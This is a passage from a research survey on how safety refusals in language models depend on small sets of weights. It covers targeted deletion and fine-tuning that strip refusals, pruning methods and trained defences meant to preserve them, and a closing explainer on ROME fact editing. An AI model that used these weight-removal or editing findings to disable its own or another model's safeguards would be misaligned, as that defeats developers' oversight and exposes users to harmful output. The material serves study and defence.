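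After losing less than 1 per cent of its weights, the 7B model kept its full accuracy and still refused 94 of the 100 plain requests, but nearly every request with an attack string succeeded. Attack strings also worked on the 13B model after it lost less than 1 per cent of its weights, although the original had resisted all of them. A test that used only plain requests would have missed most of this damage, so a developer who retests an altered model needs to include some adversarial prompts.

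Removing ranks did less harm to ability but also removed fewer refusals. Taking out fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5 per cent, made the 7B model answer up to 71 per cent of plain requests without losing accuracy. In the best results that kept accuracy at 0.60 or above, the 13B model answered only 30 to 41 per cent. One version of it answered 91 per cent, but its accuracy had dropped to 0.52.

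The experiment counted missing refusal phrases and measured ability with multiple-choice tests, so the 92 per cent figure shows how many refusals disappeared. The number of answers that were both harmful and useful could be lower.

The experiment also tested whether recognising harm and refusing depend on the same parts of the model. Language models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another through units called heads, and MLP layers, which process each word's information separately. About half of the 7B model's 1,024 heads carried enough information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95 per cent accuracy. But removing the heads that did this best stopped refusals less efficiently than removing the selected weights. Information about whether a request is harmful seems to be available in much of the network, while fewer weights turn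 it into a refusal. Those weights were easier to distinguish from the ones used for ordinary tasks when they were in the MLP layers than when they were in the attention layers.

### From sparse to brittle

Wei and colleagues suggest that safety training is brittle because refusal depends on so few weights. They propose measuring a model's brittleness by the number of these critical weights, alongside the results of attacks. If the small number of weights fully explained the brittleness, protecting them should preserve the refusals.

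The researchers froze the weights most important for safety while fine-tuning the 7B model on harmless instructions, a kind of training already known to weaken refusals. After training on the smallest dataset with no weights frozen, the model answered 53 per cent of harmful requests. Freezing about two thirds of the weights lowered that to 23 per cent. With ten times as many training examples, freezing the same weights lowered the figure only from 94 to 89 per cent.

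The model needs these weights to refuse, but keeping them intact does not guarantee that it will. The researchers think fine-tuning may create new routes through the network that bypass the old mechanism. If so, the small set of critical weights would explain why targeted deletion works so well, but not why fine-tuning works.

Refusals in these models were fragile when someone targeted them, but another experiment shows that they can survive a great deal of pruning if it removes the weights that matter least for safety. The 7B model still refused nearly all plain requests with about half its weights gone. It also became slightly more resistant to an attack that asks for several random replies and succeeds if any is harmful. In the 13B model, resistance to this attack improved slightly under one way of scoring the weights and worsened under another.

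*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a related 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in each model they studied depends largely on a single direction, or fixed pattern, in the model's internal activity. Together, the two results encouraged the view that refusal is a small, separate part added to a much larger model.

### A test on a model that reads images

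In March 2026, Elluru, Singh and colleagues tested that account in a different way in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*. They used LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which takes images as well as text. The model consists of an image encoder, a language model and a projector, which is a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Only the language model has had safety training.

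The researchers built a test of 420 pairs, each with a harmful input and a harmless counterpart. In 226 pairs the text differs, in 150 the image differs, and in 44 the harmful words appear inside the image. They pruned the model with Wanda to four levels of sparsity and also made a 4-bit version. A separate language model judged whether each reply to a harmful input was a refusal and whether it was coherent. A coherent refusal counted as genuine and an incoherent one as a failure. Any other reply counted as compliance.

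| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% pruned | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

The original model's low refusal rate is partly due to the test. The 150 pairs that differ only in the image come with a neutral question, such as a request to describe the picture, and the model usually answers it. The scoring counts that as compliance, although a description of a harmful scene may do no harm, so the 61 per cent does not measure how often the model gives dangerous answers. Elluru and colleagues describe compliance in their main text as a "coherent harmful response", which is narrower than the rule they applied.

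The split between genuine and incoherent refusals is the most useful part of the design. At 50 per cent sparsity, the two add up to 44 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the original model. Counting all refusals together would have made the heavily pruned model look safer, even though it had lost nearly half of its genuine refusals. Compliance also fell at that level, because more of the replies had become nonsense.

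Elluru and colleagues describe a sharp transition between 30 and 50 per cent sparsity. Coherence changed most sharply. For each additional per cent of weights removed, incoherent replies increased by about 0.13 points up to 30 per cent sparsity and by 0.91 points between 30 and 50 per cent, seven times as fast. Genuine refusals declined about twice as fast in the second range as in the first. The study took no measurements between 30 and 50 per cent, so the model may have broken down at some threshold or declined steadily.

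### Removing the supposed safety components

To find the parts responsible for refusal, the researchers ran the model on harmless and harmful versions of each input and swapped one component's internal activity at a time between the runs. They then measured how much each swap changed how likely the model was to begin with a refusal word rather than an answer word. The projector had the largest effect, followed mostly by attention layers 13 to 16 and MLP layers 17 and 19. Another measurement, which converts the activity at each layer into word probabilities, gave similar results. For harmful inputs, the probability of a refusal word rose from 0.05 per cent at layer 12 to 1.4 per cent at layer 16 and 19.6 per cent by layer 37.

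They then pruned only the 30 highest-ranked supposed safety components, to 50 per cent sparsity, and the model genuinely refused 32.5 per cent of the harmful inputs. Pruning random sets of 30 components instead made no measurable difference, with genuine refusals averaging 32.6 per cent over ten trials.

Pruning the other 51 components, a larger set, lowered genuine refusals further, to 27.7 per cent, and made 12.6 per cent of replies incoherent. In both cases, genuine refusals fell from the original model's 39 per cent by about 0.22 points per component pruned, so the amount of pruning seems to have mattered more than the choice of components.

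The projector may be an exception. Elluru and colleagues note that pruning it alone preserved refusals best, at 35.8 per cent, despite its top ranking, but this compares pruning one component with pruning 30. The projector's loss of 3.2 points is large compared with the average of 0.22 points per component, although it is only about 13 of the 420 inputs and could be partly noise.

The random comparison is also weaker than it appears, because the 30 components make up more than a third of the 81 that the researchers ranked. If they drew the random sets from all 81, each set would contain about 11 of the supposed safety components on average, which would obscure any difference. The researchers themselves conclude only that refusal in this model is neither fully localised nor fully diffuse, and that it depends on a pathway through the middle layers that tolerates selective damage.

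### How both results can hold

In 2024, Wei and colleagues deleted individual weights chosen from throughout the network, whereas the 2026 study thinned out whole components. Refusal can depend on a small fraction of the weights even if those weights are scattered over many layers. In that case, a search for an indispensable component would fail. The 2024 experiment got poorer results when it removed whole attention heads, which hints at this kind of scattering.

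Which weights are removed within each component may matter even more. If Elluru and colleagues used Wanda for the component test, as they did for the whole model, it would have kept the half of the weights that contributed most on the calibration texts, and the few essential to refusal could have been among them. Targeted deletion instead removes those few weights and leaves almost everything else.

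The later study's ranking also did not try to exclude components that the model needs for ordinary work. Wei and colleagues had found that this exclusion made their selection informative. Finally, Llama-2-chat had unusually thorough safety training and refused every plain request, while LLaVA refused 39 per cent of the prompts in a test that included many neutral questions, so refusal may be stored differently in the two models.

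The experiments support the claim that a model whose refusals depend on a small set of weights is vulnerable to someone who can find those weights. That dependence is not a reason to expect ordinary pruning to destroy refusals before it destroys the model's other abilities. For accidental damage, how pruning distorts the model's remaining activity is more relevant.

Elluru and colleagues compared the image-processing parts of two other models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and BLIP-VQA, before and after compression. After 50 per cent pruning, 92 and 98 per cent of the internal features they tracked were still shared with the original, but many had changed direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the shared features had an average similarity of 0.47 in one model and 0.10 in the other. The 4-bit versions kept fewer features, but these were better aligned with the originals,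 averaging 0.73 and 0.69. If refusal relies on particular directions, pruning could weaken it without removing any component. This remains a hypothesis, because the measurements concern image understanding.

### What newer models show

A small share of weights can also control refusal in a later model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) attribute the model's refusals to about 1 per cent of its weights. They could alter these weights while mostly preserving the model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge.

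Locating such weights within the network is much harder. Zong and colleagues copied weights from a safety-trained model into a twin without that training, then tested the twin on 100 harmful prompts that it had previously answered and the trained model had refused. Copying all the MLP weights made the twin refuse 61 of them, and copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. MLP layers contain most of the weights in such a model, so their size may explain part of the difference.

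Copying a small part of the network was not enough to restore refusal. The best single block of four MLP layers, layers 8 to 11, brought back 13 refusals. Six of the seven blocks together brought back 64, slightly more than all seven did, so the effect of copying one block evidently depends on which others are copied. Copying all the MLP weights also made the twin refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, which were chosen because the trained model refused them and the original twin did not.

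In a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, the same block ranked highest but restored at most 2 refusals out of 30. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is localised and sensitive to interactions, but their results support the sensitivity to interactions more strongly. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) places the relevant weights elsewhere, mostly in the first few layers and the last one, with the middle of the network largely uninvolved. The two methods measure different things, since Zong and colleagues restore refusals with transplanted weights, while *C-ΔΘ* estimates which existing connections contribute to them.

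The strongest evidence against a separate safety region comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They examined the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, including Llama 2 7B. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics mixed with 20 per cent harmful examples, and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen more if the directions had been specific to safety.

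Ponkshe and colleagues compared the changes produced by different kinds of training. Changes from harmful fine-tuning often overlapped more with those from useful fine-tuning than with those from safety training. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, which fits the 2024 finding that removing the weights or ranks most important for refusal wrecks the model. Their result does not rule out a small remainder that matters mainly for refusal, because they examined the largest directions of change, while the 2024 search was for what was left after excluding the shared weights.

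The single-direction finding also needs qualification. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) confirmed it in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Removing one direction eliminated the refusals in that test, while the model's moral judgements hardly changed (0.75 before, 0.73 after). But in GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, the reasoning written before an answer can change whether the model refuses.

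*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several distinct refusal directions in each of three chat models, built on a shared core of features. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, strengthening the internal signal for harm only once had no lasting effect on the output, but strengthening it at every word restored 65 per cent of refusals. Refusal in such a model is partly a process that continues while the model writes its reply, so a map of important weights will describe it incompletely.

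Wei and colleagues and Zong and colleagues both recommend making refusal harder to isolate, and researchers have since tried training methods that spread it more widely through the model. Such training could make targeted deletion do more damage to the model's abilities. The freezing experiment suggests that it may do less against fine-tuning, which can undo refusals without changing the original safety weights. It also can't help with copies already in circulation, including the public models from which people have removed refusals.

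## Pruning methods designed to keep or strengthen refusals

Ordinary pruning methods keep the weights that matter most for reproducing sample texts, and their scores don't account for refusals. Several research groups have tried to change that. Some of their methods help a downstream developer compress a model while preserving its refusals, and one removes weights only to make a model safer. Others help the upstream developer train a model so that its refusals survive later pruning.

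### Protecting caution during pruning

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that prunes a model anew for each batch of prompts. The method first runs a few of the prompts' tokens through part of the network to find which channels (columns of a weight matrix) are active, then skips the least important ones. This saves computation but not memory, because the next batch may need a channel that was skipped for this one.

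Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning also stores the average channel activity for harmful and for harmless prompts. It measures how far the current pattern of activity p is from a stored pattern q by summing p_c·log(p_c/q_c) over all channels c, with each pattern scaled to sum to 1. If the current pattern is clearly closer to the harmful pattern than to the harmless one, the method keeps the 30 per cent of all channels that are most active on harmful prompts and chooses the other channels to keep by ordinary importance. The inequality printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which must be a mistake, since it would protect these channels only when a prompt looked harmless.

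With 30 per cent of its channels removed by the modified method, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57 per cent of test prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. It refused 38 per cent under the original dynamic method and 32 per cent when the channels were chosen at random. The relative gain over the original method was 50 per cent for this model, apparently 37 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 13 per cent for Gemma-3-12B.

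Patel and colleagues also scored the refusals of two models, because a higher refusal rate could mean that a model refuses more of everything. They treated the unpruned model's behaviour as perfect. For Qwen, accuracy rose from 82 to 86 per cent and wrongly accepted prompts fell from 17 to 9 per cent, so at least some of the extra refusals were correct. For Llama, accuracy rose from 62 to 74 per cent, but the pruned model still accepted about a quarter of the prompts it should have refused. (The paper's text and table give slightly different figures for Llama.) The study did not test ordinary abilities such as reasoning, so whether pruning weakened them is unknown.

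*Debias-SparseGPT* protects another kind of caution, a model's tendency to answer that the facts given do not settle a question. It uses pairs of calibration texts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a sentence about women drivers and the same sentence about men. If X₀ and X₁ are a layer's inputs from the two halves of the pairs, ordinary SparseGPT uses the matrix X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest. Debias-SparseGPT adds 2(X₀ − X₁)(X₀ − X₁)ᵀ, which penalises changes in the difference between the layer's outputs for the two halves.

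The penalty gives the difference between the groups five times as much weight as the ordinary method does and leaves the weight on their average unchanged. To see this, let A be the average of the two inputs and D their difference, so that X₀ = A + D/2 and X₁ = A − D/2. The ordinary matrix then equals 2AAᵀ + 0.5DDᵀ, and the new one equals 2AAᵀ + 2.5DDᵀ.

The benefit varied widely between models. When the researchers removed one weight in every four from Llama-3.1-8B, the model correctly answered "not stated" to 60 per cent of the questions in a bias test called UnQover, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary SparseGPT and 30 per cent before pruning. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63 per cent to about 59 or 60 with either method. Qwen-2.5-7B improved less on UnQover, from 71 to 74 per cent.

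With the 2:4 pattern, the new method did worse than ordinary SparseGPT on Qwen, scoring 25 per cent against 28. Adding 256 ordinary conversations to the calibration texts helped far more than the special penalty did, raising the new method's score to 47 per cent and SparseGPT's to 42. Even with these conversations, pruning lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 69 to 54 per cent. The method targets stereotypes, and the researchers tested refusals only as a side check. Using pairs of harmful and harmless requests might make the same penalty target refusals directly.

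### Restoring a few weights afterwards

A developer who has pruned a model can put some of the weights back. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried this on six models that take both images and text, after using Wanda to prune half the weights in the language part of each. Their method switches off one attention head at a time and measures how much the model's output on harmful inputs changes. In the heads with the largest effect, it restores a pruned weight only if the weight ranks high in importance for producing refusals and not too low in importance for ordinary tasks.

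The table gives the share of harmful inputs that drew an unsafe answer, averaged over two tests. Utility is the average score on a test of image understanding and a test of reading documents.

| Model | Unsafe, original | Pruned | Restored | Utility, original | Pruned | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 90.8 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 85.9 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
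| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 70.2 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 71.1 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 75.9 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| Llama3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 76.4 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

The method restored very few of the weights that Wanda had removed: fewer than 2 in every million for Qwen2-VL, and about 2 in every 10,000 for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, which had the largest share restored. This recovered between 15 and 104 per cent of the lost safety, but both extremes reflect small differences. The model that recovered 104 per cent had lost only 3 percentage points, and the 15 per cent recovery amounts to seven answers out of 968. Five of the six models remained less safe than their originals.

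Utility hardly changed after the repair, except in Llama3.2-Vision, which lost another 2 points. These utility tests cannot show whether a restored model has started refusing harmless requests.

Li and colleagues also restored whole attention heads in two of the models, which put back 18 and 650 times as many weights, and found the resulting models slightly less safe. They suggest that some weights harm safety. The difference was one answer in 500 for one model and two in 500 for the other, which is too small to support that conclusion.

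### Pruning to make a model safer

Wei and colleagues saw a hint that removing the weights least relevant to safety could make a model slightly more resistant to attack. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on a related idea. It deletes weights that are more active when a model gives harmful answers. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could do the same job. An "unsafe ticket" would be a small network inside the model that produces its harmful answers.

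The method collects the model's own replies, uses a classifier to label them safe or unsafe, and picks 32 varied examples of each. It then calculates every weight's Wanda score on each set, counting only the replies and not the prompts, and divides the unsafe score by the safe one. The weight's size appears in both scores and almost cancels out, so the ratio mainly compares how active the weight's input is during unsafe and safe replies.

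The simplest way to use these ratios is to remove 3 per cent of the weights in one pass, evenly across the network. On Mistral-7B, this cut the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 22.8 to 11.2 per cent. But the model's utility, which another language model graded from 1 to 10, fell from 8.07 to 2.70.

The stepwise version adds up the highest ratios within each weight matrix and removes 10 per cent of the weights from the matrix with the highest total. It then recalculates everything for the altered model and repeats the step until at least 3 per cent of the weights are gone. This greedy search reduced unsafe answers to 1.7 per cent and kept utility at 6.96. A slower beam search follows five partly pruned versions at once. At each step it tries several further removals on each version and keeps the five results that make unsafe replies least likely while leaving safe ones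 likely. It did slightly better, with 1.2 per cent unsafe answers and a utility of 7.13.

Si and colleagues argue that pruning in one pass does so much damage because components contribute unequally to unsafe answers, so cutting evenly across them also removes weights from those that mainly support useful work. The beam search on Mistral-7B removed weights from only 27 components, all of them output matrices of attention or MLP layers. Recalculating the scores after each step also allows the search to account for damage already done. The experiment does not show how much each of these two advantages contributed. The researchers also chose the final model by testing candidates for both safety and utility, so it may have lost fewer weights than the one-pass version.

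The table shows the beam search's results on all eight models. The harmless prompts were chosen to look suspicious.

| Model | Unsafe answers, before / after | Harmless prompts refused, before / after | Utility, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% / 1.2% | 22.7% / 46.0% | 8.07 / 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, stored at 8 bits | 20.7% / 3.8% | 21.0% / 41.0% | 8.13 / 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% / 4.3% | 17.7% / 25.3% | 8.78 / 7.67 |
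| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% / 3.8% | 16.3% / 24.3% | 8.90 / 8.06 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 17.1% / 2.0% | 17.0% / 26.3% | 7.88 / 6.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% / 0.7% | 40.2% / 43.0% | 7.40 / 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% / 1.0% | 42.5% / 65.0% | 7.35 / 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 20.2% / 3.7% | 43.0% / 24.3% | 8.61 / 7.13 |

The drop in unsafe answers is large and consistent, but the paper understates the utility loss by calling it minimal. Every model lost between 0.4 and 1.5 points out of 10, and seven of the eight refused more harmless prompts, with Mistral-7B refusing twice as many as before. The exception was a version of Llama-3 whose safety training fine-tuning had already damaged. After pruning, it refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones.

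The low rates of unsafe answers also depend on how replies were graded. A reply counted as unsafe only if the classifier flagged it and it contained no refusal phrase, so a harmful answer with a legal warning could pass as safe. The same classifier helped choose the examples used for pruning, which may have favoured the method.

Developers also have the simpler option of leaving the weights alone and instructing the model to put safety first. With a long instruction of this kind, the original Mistral-7B gave no unsafe answers in the test and scored 7.33 for utility, slightly above the pruned model. However, it refused 60 per cent of the harmless prompts, and the instruction added 775 tokens to every request. Pruning adds no tokens, and the greedy search took under eight minutes on one processor.

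### Training refusals to survive pruning

An upstream developer can try to make refusal harder to delete. Two recent defences first look for the neurons (units inside the MLP layers) whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless requests. They then train the model to refuse with those neurons switched off, so it has to refuse using the rest of the network.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, switch the neurons off gradually, starting with the most important. Meanwhile, they train the model on pairs of replies to the same request, making the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. After training, they switch all the neurons back on, so the model has both its old and new ways of refusing.

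To test the defence, they ran an attack that searches the retrained model for neurons important to refusal and deletes them in several rounds. A grading model scored each reply from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a detailed harmful answer. The table gives the average, over 313 prompts, of each prompt's highest score from any round.

| Model | Undefended | Defended | Defended, three times as many rounds |
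|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

More rounds cannot lower this score, because only the worst reply counts. The score more than doubled for two models but stayed well below the undefended level. A different pruning attack was much more successful against two of the defended models, scoring 0.44 on Qwen-3-4B and 0.37 on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.05 or less on the other two.

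The benefit came mainly from choosing the right neurons to switch off. On Gemma-2-2B, the same training with no neurons switched off reduced the score only from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons reduced it to 0.50. Switching off all the selected neurons at the start reduced it to 0.38, and switching them off gradually reduced it to 0.23.

The side effects were small. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning rose or fell by less than 4 points, and scores on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points. After training, the models refused 1 to 4 of 100 harmless prompts containing words such as "kill", compared with 2 to 5 before. This result may understate how often the models refuse harmless prompts, because the training data included 150 other prompts from the same collection.

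*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmful training request with a harmless one. It switches off the selected neurons for the harmful request and trains the model to refuse it. For the harmless request, the neurons stay on and the model learns to match the probabilities that the original model gives to each word of its answer. Training used about 600 pairs and usually took less than an hour on one processor.

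They tested ten models by searching each defended model again for its refusal neurons and deleting them. The attack succeeded on 1 to 44 of 313 harmful prompts, compared with 80 to 279 for the original models. On three of the models, they also tested training without switching off any neurons. The attack then succeeded on 120 to 225 prompts, compared with 2 to 7 under the full method. Like the Gemma-2-2B comparison, this shows that ordinary refusal training alone gives much less protection against pruning.

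The paired harmless requests also help prevent needless refusals. When Ying and colleagues left out the part of the training that matches the original's answers, the three models used refusal phrases in 27 to 73 of 100 replies to mathematics questions, compared with none under the full method. However, mathematics questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so this is an easier test of over-refusal than the suspicious-looking prompts that Si and colleagues used.

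The effect on ability depended on the model. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 33 to 26 per cent in Gemma-7B and from 90 to 88 per cent in Phi-4, but rose from 74 to 79 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

A further experiment on Llama-3.2-1B tested a defended model as an attacker deleted more and more of it. Harmful answers never exceeded 18 out of 313, and at the highest level of deletion none of the model's replies made sense. Removing refusals this way would destroy the model before the attacker got much use from it.

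### Cooperative and uncooperative modifiers

Two claims about these methods are easily confused. The first is that a downstream developer who wants to preserve refusals can do so while altering a model. The second is that technical measures can stop a developer who wants to remove refusals or doesn't care about them.

*Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning* and *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* support the first claim, although both recover only part of what pruning loses. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* supports a stronger version because it made models safer than before, though they also refused more harmless requests. The evidence from *Debias-SparseGPT* is mostly about avoiding stereotypes and less about refusals.

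None of these four methods can stop someone from using an ordinary pruning method instead. Anyone who has the weights can also undo the protection, for example by removing the check for harmful prompts from the software or deleting the restored weights again. If the original model is public, they can start from that.

Si and colleagues tested their pruned Mistral-7B with four automated attacks that rewrite harmful prompts. The attacks succeeded 46 to 54 per cent of the time on the original model and 1 to 22 per cent of the time after pruning. That is useful for a hosted service, but it does not show that the model would resist someone who can change its weights. The researchers found that the pruned model processed unsafe prompts almost exactly as before and mainly became less likely to begin an unsafe reply. Fine-tuning may therefore still be able to bring out the knowledge behind those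 replies.

Of the six, only *Addition by Subtraction* and *Mask2Shield* test the second claim. They support a narrow form of it, that the upstream developer can make it much harder for an attacker to remove refusals by deleting neurons. Neither shows that refusals would survive an attacker who can choose another method. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude hostile fine-tuning from the attacks they set out to resist, and Ying and colleagues state that they did not test retraining or unrestricted changes to the weights.

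The pruning tests don't measure whether spreading refusal across more neurons would slow its removal by fine-tuning. That gap is serious because anyone who can delete neurons from a model also has the access needed to fine-tune it, and fine-tuning could undo most of Llama 2's refusals even with many safety weights frozen.

None of the results described here for the six methods come from a model fine-tuned after pruning. The closest is the Llama-3 model in the study by Si and colleagues, which was fine-tuned before pruning. This gap matters to cooperative developers too, because retraining a pruned model can change its refusals again. The evidence that these developers can preserve refusals covers only the pruning step.

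A proper test of the second claim would give attackers the defended weights and let them prune, fine-tune or do both. It would measure how much time, data and computing they need to get coherent harmful answers, compared with what they need for the undefended model.

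## ROME, a method for changing a single fact

Pruning only removes weights, so a developer who wants to change a model's answer to one question has to write something new into it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to do this, called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In their best-known demonstration, they edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and the only new information they supplied was a single statement that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The edited model then described a train journey to Rome when asked how to get from Berlin to the tower, and named the Vatican when asked what stood opposite it.

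The ROME paper tests its method with a false fact because an unedited model would hardly ever put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so any such answer must come from the edit.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a procedure called causal tracing to decide which weights to change. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and recorded its internal activity at every token and layer. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent the tower's name, which obscured the subject and made "Paris" unlikely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, but restored the recorded activity at one token in one layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Paris" returned.

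They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, gets right. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the normal run and 8.5 per cent in the noisy one. Restoring the activity at the last token of the subject's name raised the noisy-run average to 15.0 per cent at the best layer, around the 15th. Activity at the very end of the sentence also mattered, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. The new finding was the effect at the earlier site, where the model has processed "The Eiffel Tower" but not yet the words about its location.

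The researchers then restored the contributions of MLP layers and attention layers separately. The MLP layers in the middle of the network had the larger effect at the end of the subject's name, while attention had the larger effect at the end of the sentence. They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored information about a subject as the model processes the end of the name, and that attention later carries the relevant part to the position where the model produces its answer.

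This location is only approximate. Restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, although ROME itself changes only one. The last token of the subject's name is also not always the important one. For "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" was enough to retrieve the manufacturer.

### A layer as a memory

An MLP layer contains two weight matrices. The first, together with a simple non-linear step, turns the incoming activity into a long list of numbers, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies this list and returns another, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject and v as the value stored for that subject. ROME leaves the first matrix alone and changes W so that the tower's key produces a new value.

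The edit needs a key k* and a value v*. To get the key, the researchers put about 50 short random texts in front of "The Eiffel Tower" and average the keys recorded at the last token of the name. To get the value, they search for a list of numbers that makes the model predict "Rome" when the list replaces the layer's normal output at that token. They adjust the list in small steps, each of which makes "Rome" more likely. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what it was, so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. No weights change during this search.

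The new matrix W′ then follows from a formula:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here Wk* is the value the old matrix returns for the tower, so v* − Wk* is the change required. The matrix C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of other things the layer processes. C describes how these keys vary together, as the matrix H in SparseGPT does for a layer's inputs, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so multiplying L by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ gives a table of the same shape as W. The denominator of L is a single number that scales the change so that W′k* equals v* exactly. Of all the matrices that return v* for the tower, W′ changes the outputs for the keys in K the least, measured by the sum of the squared changes.

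The matrix added to W has rank one, which gives the method its name. It changes the output for every key k that overlaps with the tower's key, k*. The change is v* − Wk* multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, a fraction that is 1 for the tower's key and 0 for a key with no overlap.

For a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns any list unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (1, 1). The old output for k* is (1, 0), so the required change is (0, 1). The denominator is 1, so L = (0, 1), and the rows of the new matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The new matrix returns (1, 1) for k*, as intended, and still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1). But the output for the key (0.8, 0.6) moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 1.4), because that key overlaps with k* and receives 0.8 of the change. If (0.8, 0.6) were the key for another Paris monument, the edit would also push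 the model's answer about that monument's location towards Rome.

The matrix C reduces this leakage for common keys. Suppose (0.8, 0.6) occurs nine times in the sample, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. The formula then moves the output for (0.8, 0.6) only to about (0.8, 0.79). However, the output for (0, 1), which the first version of the edit did not change, now falls to about (0, −0.02). The total disturbance is much smaller, but most of it now affects a rarer key. A test that covers only familiar subjects could miss this damage.

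### Four tests of an edit

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that researchers test after an edit. The table illustrates them with examples about the Eiffel Tower.

| Test | What a good edit achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The new answer appears for the prompt used in the edit | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" leads to Rome |
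| Generalisation | It also appears when the prompt is reworded | "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" leads to Rome |
| Locality | Unrelated answers stay the same | The Louvre is still in Paris |
| Portability | Reasoning that depends on the fact uses the new version | People who live near the tower mostly speak Italian |

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, to measure the first three. The table shows success rates, in percent, on GPT-J for 2,000 of these statements. MEND, one of the methods they compared, trains a second network to predict suitable weight changes.

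| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns, but the scoring was lenient. An edit counted as reliable if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would have written something else. Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME and models edited with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

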